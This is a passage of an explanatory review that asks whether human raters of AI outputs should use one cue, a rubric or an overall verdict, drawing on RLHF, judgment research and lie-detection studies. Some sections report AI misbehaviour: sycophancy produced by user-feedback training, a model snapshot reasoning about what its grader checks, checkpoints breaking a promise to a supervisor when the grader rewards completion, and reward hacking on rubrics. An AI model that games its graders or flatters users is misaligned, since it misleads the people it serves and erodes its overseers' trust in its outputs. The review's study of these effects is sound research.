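# Simple rules or holistic judgment for human raters of AI outputs

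## How human judgments train AI models, and when an output is strategic

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. In a typical task, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use some of these judgments only to test a model. They use others in training, adjusting the model so that it produces more of what people preferred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8, for example, mentions preference selection among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. An AI model that does a rater's job is called an AI judge.

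Developers have to decide whether to tell raters to apply one simple rule, work through a list of criteria, or give an overall verdict. Which instruction yields the most accurate judgments, and does the answer change once a model has learned from those judgments what raters approve of?

Most of what researchers know about simple rules comes from studies of people judging other people, especially lie-detection experiments, where relying on one good cue has beaten free judgment. Research on how lists of criteria hold up when models are trained to satisfy them has mostly used AI judges. Human raters of AI outputs only partly resemble the judges in either body of work.

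### From a verdict to a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score called a reward, and shifts toward outputs that scored well. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as something that chooses outputs.

A developer first takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it to imitate examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and raters compare or rank them. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that comparisons help with the inconsistency of absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a comparison records which answer won but may hide by how much.

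Raters cannot read every answer that a training run produces, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, r. In the usual formulation, which goes back to work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

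When the two outputs have equal numbers, the predicted chance that raters choose A is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A leads by one point and about 88% when A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. A statistical overview, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the result as a hidden reward function inferred from noisy and possibly conflicting preferences.

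The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the version it started from. Developers usually repeat the process by collecting fresh comparisons on the updated model's answers, refitting the reward model and training again. Some methods skip the reward model and update the policy directly from the comparisons. Others replace the reward model with an AI judge, which makes it easy to score answers in bulk but may pass the judge's biases on to the policy.

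In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this last kind of loop on medical and science questions. For each question, the policy generated 16 answers, the model GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the algorithm used the scores to update the policy. The medical set has about 20,000 questions, so one pass through it produces about 320,000 scored answers.

This chain passes on the rater's score but not the reasons for it. Suppose raters keep choosing the better-argued answer, which also tends to be longer. Their choices then fit a preference for good arguments and a preference for length equally well, and only cases where the better-argued answer isn't the longer one can distinguish the two. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models fitted to human preferences tend to pick up such surface features, including length, formatting quirks and the raters' own biases.

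### One question judged in three ways

A person taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI model whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A is two sentences long. It warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding for people on warfarin and says paracetamol is usually safer. Answer B fills a page and has headings. It gives the same warning and alternative and suggests talking to a pharmacist, but it also wrongly says that a small dose of ibuprofen taken with food does no harm.

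Raters can't observe an answer's quality directly, so they rely on cues, which are observable features of an output that serve as signs of its quality or truth. Style cues, such as length, a confident tone and neat headings, are found in the text alone. Checkable cues are ones the rater can test against evidence outside the answer, such as whether advice about a drug agrees with its official leaflet.

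Under a single-cue rule, the rater judges by the best available cue and ignores everything else. In this case, the rule might be "Prefer the answer whose advice on combining the two drugs agrees with the leaflet." Answer A wins because B's closing reassurance contradicts the leaflet. B gets no credit for its good advice to see a pharmacist. The quality of the judgment depends on the cue, since a rater told to "prefer the answer that covers more ground" would also be following a single-cue rule but would pick B.

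A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which the rater scores each answer. One for this question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk | +5 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | yes | yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | no | yes |
| Claims that a small dose is harmless | −4 | no | yes |

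*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way of turning such a list into a reward. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the reward is the total weight of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, divided by the total weight of all the features. Answer A gets (5 + 3 + 4) / 14, or 0.86, and answer B gets (5 + 3 + 2) / 14, or 0.71. If the rubric's writer had not thought of the fourth line, B would score higher than A, with 1 against 0.8.

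In holistic judgment, the rater gives one overall verdict without a fixed list of criteria or a set way of combining them. The rater reads both answers and picks one, or gives each a mark out of ten. The instruction lets raters decide what matters most. A pharmacist would probably catch B's last line and let it outweigh everything else, while a hurried rater with no medical training might well prefer B because it looks complete.

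These methods overlap. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric can have just one criterion, as when a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution. That check tests correctness itself, though, unlike a cue, which is only a sign of correctness. They also tried a hybrid in which the AI judge read a fixed list of criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, with no set rule for combining the criteria.

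### Strategic outputs and where they come from

An output is strategic if training, or the model's own reasoning, has shaped it to win approval, deserved or not. Answer B might be an honest mistake, but it would be strategic if its headings and soothing last line were there because people tend to like them.

Training can produce strategic outputs without any intent on the model's part. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery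 in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The raters were ordinary users giving a holistic verdict with one click. If agreeable answers get more approval, training on that approval makes them more common, even if the model never planned to flatter anyone.

Separately, a model may reason about how its output will be evaluated. Anthropic's clearest examples come from an early training snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the model had to add a post to a small business's scheduling tool. The task didn't mention grading, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "So the grader probably checks", and listed a discount code, a web address and the absence of hashtags. Anthropic found such cases concerning because they imply that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. The company saw no clear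 instances of equally explicit reasoning in the final model, and misleading claims about task success became less common overall.

Reasoning of this kind is hard to detect from behavior, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader acts the same as one that aims to satisfy its user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

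A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. The grader was automated and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so this is evidence more of what reward can produce than of how released models behave. Open reasoning of this sort appears to be rare in released models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) searched a sample of ChatGPT traffic for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that was not part of the task's scenario, and confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. They caution that models may also learn not to write such reasoning down.

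Both sources can lead to gaming, which means raising the score on a criterion without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking when a policy does it in training, so that its reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking has occurred in models trained on rubrics.

### What the developer does with the rating

How much pressure a verdict puts on a cue depends heavily on how the developer uses the verdict. The pressure is lowest in a one-off evaluation, where the developer looks at the ratings but does not feed them back into the model. Before a release, OpenAI runs test sets, gives the new version to a small share of users, and has experienced staff talk to it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". If nothing has yet rewarded the model for displaying a cue, the cue should indicate quality about as often as it did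 before.

Choosing the best of several outputs increases the selection pressure on a cue, even though the policy stays the same. If 5% of answers display the cue without the quality it stands for, the chance of at least one such answer is 56% among 16 independent answers and 96% among 64. A rater who picks by that cue alone cannot tell these answers from ones that also have the quality.

Unlike selection, repeated training changes the policy itself, so each round starts from outputs that already lean toward whatever the last round rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for its playful style unintentionally favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, such answers tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them.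 The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions of the creatures also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made these mentions more frequent, answers containing them went into the data for later fine-tuning, and the next model produced them even more readily.

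A one-off evaluation can turn into training. A developer who repeatedly tests a model and adjusts it until it passes is training against the evaluation, only slowly and by hand. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise this worry about cases where developers catch misbehavior after release, turn it into new evaluations and then optimize against them.

### Reading a criterion and being rewarded for it

A policy can learn a criterion through disclosure, which means that someone states the criterion in words. The developer might put the rubric into the model's instructions, or documents about the grader might end up in its training text, as in the o3 experiment. A policy can also learn a criterion through reward alone, so keeping a rubric secret does not prevent the policy trained on it from learning what it rewards. For example, a model trained on the warfarin rubric would learn to mention pharmacists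 even if nobody had shown it the line about them.

Disclosure conveys the criterion as written, while reward conveys it as the judge applied it, along with any unwritten preferences, such as a liking for agreement.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to measure how close reward brings a policy to the answers it would give after reading the rubric, using AI judges and questions in medicine and science. At intervals during training, they gave the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compared how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. When an accurate judge supplied the reward, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training. Under a less accurate judge, it shrank until about the middle of training and then leveled off or grew again, although the judge's scores kept rising. By then the policy was still learning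 to satisfy the judge but was no longer moving toward the criteria the judge was supposed to apply.

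## Why a judge can do better by ignoring information

The case for single-cue rules comes from psychologists who study how people predict things they can't observe directly. They have compared simple rules with statistical formulas and expert judgment in predictions about cities, patients, students and firms, but not AI outputs.

Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that whether a simple rule is rational depends on the environment in which someone uses it. The theory is therefore largely about which environments suit which rules.

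### The lens model

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. On one side of the lens is the fact the judge wants to know, such as how well an applicant will do the job, and on the other is the judge's verdict. Each cue has some real connection with the fact, and the judge gives each cue some weight. Verdicts are more accurate the more closely the weights match the connections and the more consistently the judge applies them.

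Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, explain how researchers use the model to find out why a judge goes wrong. They fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. Four correlations follow:

- R_e is how well the best formula predicts the outcome.
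- G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with the best one.
- R_s is how closely the judge's actual verdicts follow the judge's own formula, which measures consistency.
- C is how much the judge knows that neither formula captures.

The accuracy of the verdicts, measured as their correlation with the outcome, is then

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

A judge with good weights (G = 0.9), fairly informative cues (R_e = 0.6), middling consistency (R_s = 0.7) and no extra insight (C = 0) has an accuracy of 0.38. Applying the same weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.54. This may explain why a formula fitted to an expert's past verdicts usually predicts better than the expert, a result that Kuncel and colleagues call one of the most striking in the field. Experts depart from their own formula when a case seems special, and those departures are mostly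 errors. Studies typically find that C is zero or very small.

A single-cue rule should make a rater more consistent because it leaves only one thing to look at. But it lowers R_e, since the rater loses whatever the other cues would have added.

### Take-the-best, step by step

The best-known simple rule in this literature is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It has three parts:

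1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Decide: choose the city that has it, and guess if no cue separates the two.

In the original version, someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one without looking at any other cue.

Cue validity is the share of correct answers among the cases in which the cue gives an answer at all:

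validity = right inferences / (right inferences + wrong inferences)

One of the nine cues was whether the city had a soccer team in the top league. Among pairs where only one city had a team, that city was larger 87% of the time, so the cue's validity is 0.87. Pairs where both cities or neither had a team don't count toward validity.

A highly valid cue is of little use if it rarely separates the options. Being the national capital had a validity of 1, but it separated only 2% of the pairs. The soccer cue had a validity of 0.87 and separated 30%. Someone who used the soccer cue alone and guessed in all other cases would be right about 61% of the time (0.30 × 0.87 + 0.70 × 0.50). Take-the-best avoids most of this guessing by moving on to the next cue, which a strict single-cue rule does not allow. Raters would have the same problem if both answers to the warfarin question agreed with the leaflet.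 The rule "prefer the answer that agrees with the leaflet" would not separate them, so the developer would have to supply a second step.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew more or less about the 83 largest German cities and had each judge all 3,403 pairs. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that fits a weight to every cue, scored 65.7%, and tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each city, scored 65.6%. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods used all 20. Many decision theorists had expected the simple rule to lose clearly, but it tied with the others on accuracy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave take-the-best the correct order of the cues, which a real judge would have to learn. A variant that tried the cues in random order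 scored 64.7%, so even a poor ordering lowered accuracy only slightly on average.

Take-the-best compares two objects, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree sorts one object at a time. The tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a verdict. A tree for medical answers might first ask whether the answer contradicts the drug's leaflet and reject it if so. It might then ask whether the answer mentions the main danger and accept it only if it does. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a similar rule for heart attack patients. It used three yes-or-no cues to sort patients into high and low risk, and was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

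### When the best cue should overrule the others

Ignoring information can be the right policy even for a judge with unlimited time. Suppose a judge has three cues, each of which always favors one of two answers. The cues are right 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and they are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely.

A majority vote of the three cues is right 72.2% of the time, which is worse than the best cue alone. The two weaker cues outvote the best one in 21% of cases. The best cue is right in most of these (14.4% of all cases) and wrong in the rest (6.6%), so following the majority loses more correct answers than it gains.

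A vote with the right weights avoids this mistake. When cues are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the optimal weight for a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The weights here are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20. The two weaker cues add up to only 0.61, so they can never outvote the best one. The optimal method therefore always agrees with the best cue, and a judge who uses only that cue is just as accurate.

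Small changes in the numbers reverse the result. If the cues are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the two weaker ones have a combined weight of 1.69 and should override the best cue when both disagree with it. A simple majority vote is then right 82.6% of the time, against 80% for the best cue alone. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) showed in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons* that, with independent cues, take-the-best is optimal if each cue's log-odds exceeds the total for all the cues ranked below it. Under other conditions, tallying can be more accurate.

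*Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a critical reply to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, argues that simple rules can succeed only by approximating what a fully rational method would do. The three-cue example supports this argument, because the single cue does well there by matching the optimal vote. The practical consequence for a developer choosing an instruction is that someone has to know roughly how valid the cues are before telling raters to ignore all but one.

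### Bias, variance and the danger of fitting too closely

The example took the validities as known. In practice a judge has to estimate them from experience, and this is where Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, locate the main advantage of simple rules. They start from a standard result in statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method learns from many different samples of the same world, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible method can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also picks up accidents of the sample it learned from. A rigid method may miss part of the pattern, but those accidents affect it less.

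Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented town where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted curves of different complexity to them. A quadratic curve predicted new readings better than a degree-10 curve, even though the quadratic is biased because it cannot match the true shape, and the degree-10 curve can match it and has no bias. The degree-10 curve did worse because it also fitted the noise in each sample.

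The same thing seems to happen with cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 real datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best was the most accurate on average on the second half, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

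Take-the-best does well partly because it ignores how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton also tried a more careful version that recalculated each cue's validity given the cues already checked. In the city task, this version did worse on new cases, about as badly as neural networks and other complex methods. Each recalculation used fewer cases than the last, so its results depended more on chance.

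Similar results exist outside the laboratory. Retail managers often treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive. In one study, this single-cue rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more of their purchase history.

By the same reasoning, a rater who has learned the true quality of only a few dozen answers has little basis for precise weights and might do better with a crude rule. This is an extrapolation, because these comparisons were between formulas and did not test whether people can follow a simple rule when they can see other cues.

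### Where simple rules lose

Simple rules lose some of their advantage when data are plentiful. With enough examples, a flexible method can tell real patterns from accidents, so its variance shrinks and the simple rule's bias matters more. How much data this takes is an open question for any given task. In one study of the German cities, complex methods pulled ahead once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. But when Brighton reanalyzed the contest using only cities the methods had not seen, take-the-best led at every sample size. The argument for simplicity applies more strongly to a rater with a short training session than to a reward model fitted to a very large pool of comparisons.

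A single-cue rule also does worse when there are several other useful cues, as the 80-70-70 example showed, provided the cues are separate sources of evidence. Length and neat headings may both come from the same writing habit, and then their agreement is little more evidence than either one alone. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite work in which take-the-best did as well as or better than a rule requiring two cues to agree when the cues were highly correlated. They recommend the two-cue rule when the judge doesn't know which cue is best and looking up another takes little effort.

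A change in the environment is more dangerous. In the first three-cue example, suppose that the best cue's accuracy falls from 80% to p while the other two stay the same. The majority vote is then right with probability 0.33 + 0.49p. Following the single cue is still more accurate as long as p is above about 65%. If p falls to 50%, a rater who follows that cue is guessing, while the vote is still right 57.5% of the time. The rater also has no way to notice the change, having been told to ignore the cues that might have revealed it.

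### Formulas against experts

A much larger body of research compares combining information in one's head with combining it by formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two methods clinical and mechanical. Clinical judgment relies on informal reflection, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and resembles how raters reach a holistic verdict. The mechanical method applies the same explicit procedure to every case.

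Paul Meehl started the debate with a 1954 book reviewing about 20 studies, in which formulas generally predicted better than clinicians. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies and concluded that formulas almost always predicted at least as well. The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

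Kuncel and colleagues found larger differences in hiring and university admissions. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same kinds of information. The figures are correlations with the later outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
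| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the formula used. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but it never fell behind the experts.

A formula can predict better than a judge even when nobody has optimized its weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate graduate students in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ones. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48, while a formula with fitted weights reached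 0.38 on new data. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, but the three methods ranked in the same order in the two other studies of student grades that Dawes lists.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, while the doctors' overall ratings did not.

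This research supports consistency more than it supports using a single cue. The winning formulas nearly always combined several cues, so the closer parallel for raters is a rubric with fixed weights. However, one result in Dawes's paper does favor a single cue. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and were right 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of the firms, and only nine officers beat it. Dawes mentions the ratio in a footnote and doesn't indicate that it was chosen in advance, so the result may overstate the rule's accuracy.

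### When the judged party can respond

All of these comparisons assume that what is being judged does not change in response to the rule. Using take-the-best does not change which German cities have soccer teams. Job applicants can rehearse for an interview, but the hiring studies compared formulas and experts on applicants who had not adapted to the formula. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a weighted formula keeps most of its predictive power in a changing world unless the relationship between a cue and the outcome reverses, and they know of no case in which this has happened. An applicant or a policy in training could cause such a reversal by learning to display a cue in place of the quality it is supposed to indicate.

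Gigerenzer and Goldstein knew that cues can mislead. Their paper opens with male toads that judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak, and it notes that a tiny toad may have a deep croak. In 2003 the philosopher Kim Sterelny turned this into an objection to the whole approach. He wrote that "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," and argued that simple rules fail against intelligent competitors.

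In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) simulated two-player games in which the players did not know what kind of opponent they faced and some of the payoffs were missing. They compared eight simple rules with random play and with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The simple rules did well and held up better than the equilibrium strategy across different opponents. One of the strongest rules ignored the opponent's payoffs. It treated all of the opponent's moves as equally likely and chose the action with the highest average payoff.

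This answers part of Sterelny's objection. Simple rules can work against opponents with their own interests, at least in games played once, where the opponent has no chance to learn the rule. A one-off evaluation of an AI model is somewhat like such a game, but repeated training gives the model chances to learn the rule.

Simple strategies have also done well in some repeated games. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig mention tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over a long enough series, an opponent who works out this rule does best by cooperating, as the tit-for-tat player wants. But if a rater's rule is "prefer the longer answer", a policy that learns it does best by padding. Lie-detection experiments are closer to the rater's problem, because a liar gains by showing the judge misleading cues.

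## The lie-detection experiments in which one cue beat free judgment

People are poor at telling lies from truths. Across experiments with a total of 24,483 people, judges were right about 54% of the time, only four points better than guessing, and professionals who regularly judge whether people are lying did no better. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) attribute this to people relying on the wrong cues, such as looking away, which is widely believed to be a sign of lying, and to most cues being weak even when people read them correctly. In an earlier review of 88 behavioral cues, the median effect was d = 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, and at 0.10 the values for liars and truth tellers overlap by 96%.

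Trainers have usually tried to improve lie detection by adding cues. One method uses 52 of them and takes three weeks to learn, and a US program that cost $900 million taught airport staff to watch for 92. Such training has had limited success. Verschuere and colleagues instead dropped every cue but one. In most of their nine studies they kept detailedness, meaning how richly a statement describes people, places, actions and times. In theory, someone who lived through an event can draw on memories, while a liar has to invent details and risks exposure by doing so. In all nine studies, people judged other people.

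### Ratings that separated truths from lies

In Study 1, 39 psychology students each read 16 accounts from an earlier experiment on a Dutch campus. Half of the writers in that experiment had just staged the theft of an exam and wrote a false account of what they had been doing. The other half described their activities truthfully. One group of students rated how truthful each account was, on a scale from −100 to +100, and could use any cue they liked. The other group used the same scale to rate how verifiable each account was, meaning whether the activities had been recorded, documented or seen by an identifiable witness. The researchers did not mention deception to this second group.

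Four more studies followed the same pattern, and Study 7 replaced free judgment with a poor cue. The last two columns give the difference between the ratings of truthful and deceptive statements.

| Study | Raters | Material | d when rating the cue | d in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Dutch written alibis | 0.89 (verifiability) | 0.10 (free judgment) |
| 2 and 3 | 338 | the same alibis | 1.11 (detailedness), 1.05 (verifiability) | 0.06 (free judgment) |
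| 4 | 192 | German interview transcripts | 0.75 (detailedness) | 0.01 (free judgment) |
| 5 | 150 | the Dutch alibis | 1.02 (detailedness, lying not mentioned) | 0.97 (detailedness, lying mentioned) |
| 7 | 171 | 12 videotaped interviews | 1.73 (detailedness) | 0.21 (gaze aversion) |

Study 2 alone was too small to be conclusive. Its free-judgment group did fairly well (d = 0.39), and the predicted difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the experiment in Study 3 with about twice as many people, and this time the free-judgment group did no better than chance. They then combined the data from both studies.

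Study 5 tested whether raters would fall back on stereotypes if they knew that the aim was to catch liars, and found that they did not. Study 7 tested whether any single cue would work. Raters' scores for gaze aversion correlated 0.94 with stopwatch measurements, but the liars and the truth tellers in the videos both looked away about 60% of the time, so the scores were almost useless for detecting lies.

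These d values are much larger than the 0.10 for a typical behavioral cue, but the two aren't comparable. Here, each rater's scores are first averaged over several truths and several lies, which removes much of the noise, and d then shows how consistently raters scored the truths higher. Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. For Studies 2 and 3, Verschuere and colleagues averaged all the ratings of each alibi, found the cutoff that best separated truths from lies in one study, and applied it to the other. Detailedness ratings classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly and verifiability ratings 69% to 70%, against 50% to 52% for truthfulness ratings. These figures describe a group's averaged ratings, not the accuracy of individual raters. Both studies also used the same 64 alibis, so the test of the cutoff involved new raters but not new alibis.

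### From rating a cue to giving a verdict

In Studies 1 to 5, the cue groups rated detail or verifiability without judging whether anyone was lying. The researchers compared those scores with other people's ratings of truthfulness. A reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that the cue groups were labeling the statements, not detecting deception. Verschuere and colleagues replied that free truthfulness ratings are the usual control condition in this field, which makes their results comparable with earlier work.

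The reviewer had a point, though. The ratings show that the truthful statements contained more detail and that untrained people can see this. To reach a verdict from a detail rating, a rater also has to know whether more detail suggests truth or lying, and how much detail is enough. Many people don't know whether liars give more or less detail. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) reports that, of 246 people asked, 35% said that liars give less, 37% said that they give more and 27% saw no difference. In Studies 1 to 5, the researchers themselves treated more detail as a sign of truth when they analyzed the scores.

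In Study 6, four student experimenters interviewed 44 students about the previous half hour and judged whether each was telling the truth. Twenty-one of the students had staged the theft of an exam, and 23 had been looking for places to study. Before the interviews, another experimenter told all the students that they were suspects, that a credible account would earn extra course credit, and that their statement would be checked for verifiability. The interviewers did not know who was lying. They encouraged each student to talk for ten minutes, scored the account's detail from 0 to 10, and judged it truthful if it scored six or more. This rule was right for 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the deceptive ones, or 79% overall.

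That figure is the most impressive in the paper, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. Study 6 had no comparison group, so nobody knows how well the interviewers would have done without the rule. The long interviews also gave truth tellers room to add detail, and the warning about checks may have discouraged liars from inventing any.

Another reviewer objected that people judging freely may not know any valid cues, so outperforming them with one cue does not show that one cue is better than several. The editors asked for new experiments, and Verschuere and colleagues added Studies 8 and 9, in which two groups judged whether the interviews from Study 6 were true or false. The one-cue group rated each transcript's detail and read that "truths are typically more detailed than lies". The other group rated detail and three more cues, and read that truths usually contain more of all four.

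In Study 8, 99 raters each judged 12 transcripts. The one-cue group was right 58.93% of the time and the four-cue group 54.26%, a gap of about half a transcript per person. The four-cue group was at a disadvantage because trained coders had found one of its cues, admitting a lack of memory, equally often in truths and lies. Study 9 replaced this cue with spontaneous corrections, which were more common in the truthful accounts. With 382 raters and shortened transcripts, the one-cue group was right 66.41% of the time and the four-cue group 59.14%.

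In Study 9 of *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, the four-cue raters picked up the best cue, detail, almost as well as the one-cue raters did. Both groups gave the truthful accounts higher detail scores (d = 1.21 for four-cue raters and d = 1.25 for one-cue raters, according to the supplement). The four-cue raters lost accuracy when they turned their ratings into a verdict, which fits Dawes's explanation that people are better at coding cues than at combining them.

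It also limits what the two studies can show about rubrics. The four-cue raters filled in a checklist and then combined the scores in their heads, with no weights. Neither study included a rubric with fixed weights, which would have combined the scores for them.

### One cue or a cutoff?

Another, more important difference from Study 8 is that the one-cue group in Study 9 received the rule from Study 6, which was to call a statement truthful if its detail score was six or more and deceptive if it was five or less. The four-cue group received no such rule, so the larger gap in Study 9 could have come from using one cue, from having a cutoff, or from both.

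In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in a replication with 549 people. They ran the four-cue condition alongside two one-cue conditions, one with the cutoff and one without. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Experiment | One cue, no cutoff | One cue with cutoff | Four cues, no cutoff |
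|---|---|---|---|
| Study 8 | 58.9% | not tested | 54.3% |
| Study 9 | not tested | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Without the cutoff, the one-cue group did slightly worse than the four-cue group, so the advantage in Study 8 did not replicate. The Bayes factor was 0.06, meaning the data fitted no advantage about 17 times better than a real advantage. With the cutoff, the one-cue group did better, and Zickfeld and Elbæk count Study 9 as replicated. But the lead was only 2.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the original, and the Bayes factor of 1.23 is inconclusive.

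On these figures, most of the improvement came from the cutoff. Adding it to the one-cue instruction raised accuracy by 4.6 points, whereas cutting four cues to one without it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. None of these experiments tested four cues with a cutoff, in which raters might average their four scores and accept a statement at six or above. The research on formulas and experts suggests that such a group would do well.

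A cutoff has to suit the material. The cutoff of six was an informed guess that split the scale roughly in half, and it happened to fit these interviews. In Study 9, the one-cue group rated truthful accounts 6.35 for detail on average and deceptive ones 4.41, so a line between five and six separated the two averages. If the lies were more detailed, raters using the same cutoff would judge most of them truthful.

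A rater who compares two AI answers side by side only needs to know whether more of the cue is better or worse, while a rater who accepts or rejects answers one at a time also needs a cutoff. The lie-detection experiments tested only one-at-a-time judgments, and giving raters the cue without the cutoff was not reliably better than giving them a list.

### Cues that are hard to ignore

In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters find a single-cue rule hard to follow when some other cue is vivid. Their three studies used the interviews from Study 6. All raters gave true-or-false verdicts, and those told to use detail also had the cutoff of six. This group followed the cutoff more than 92% of the time in every study.

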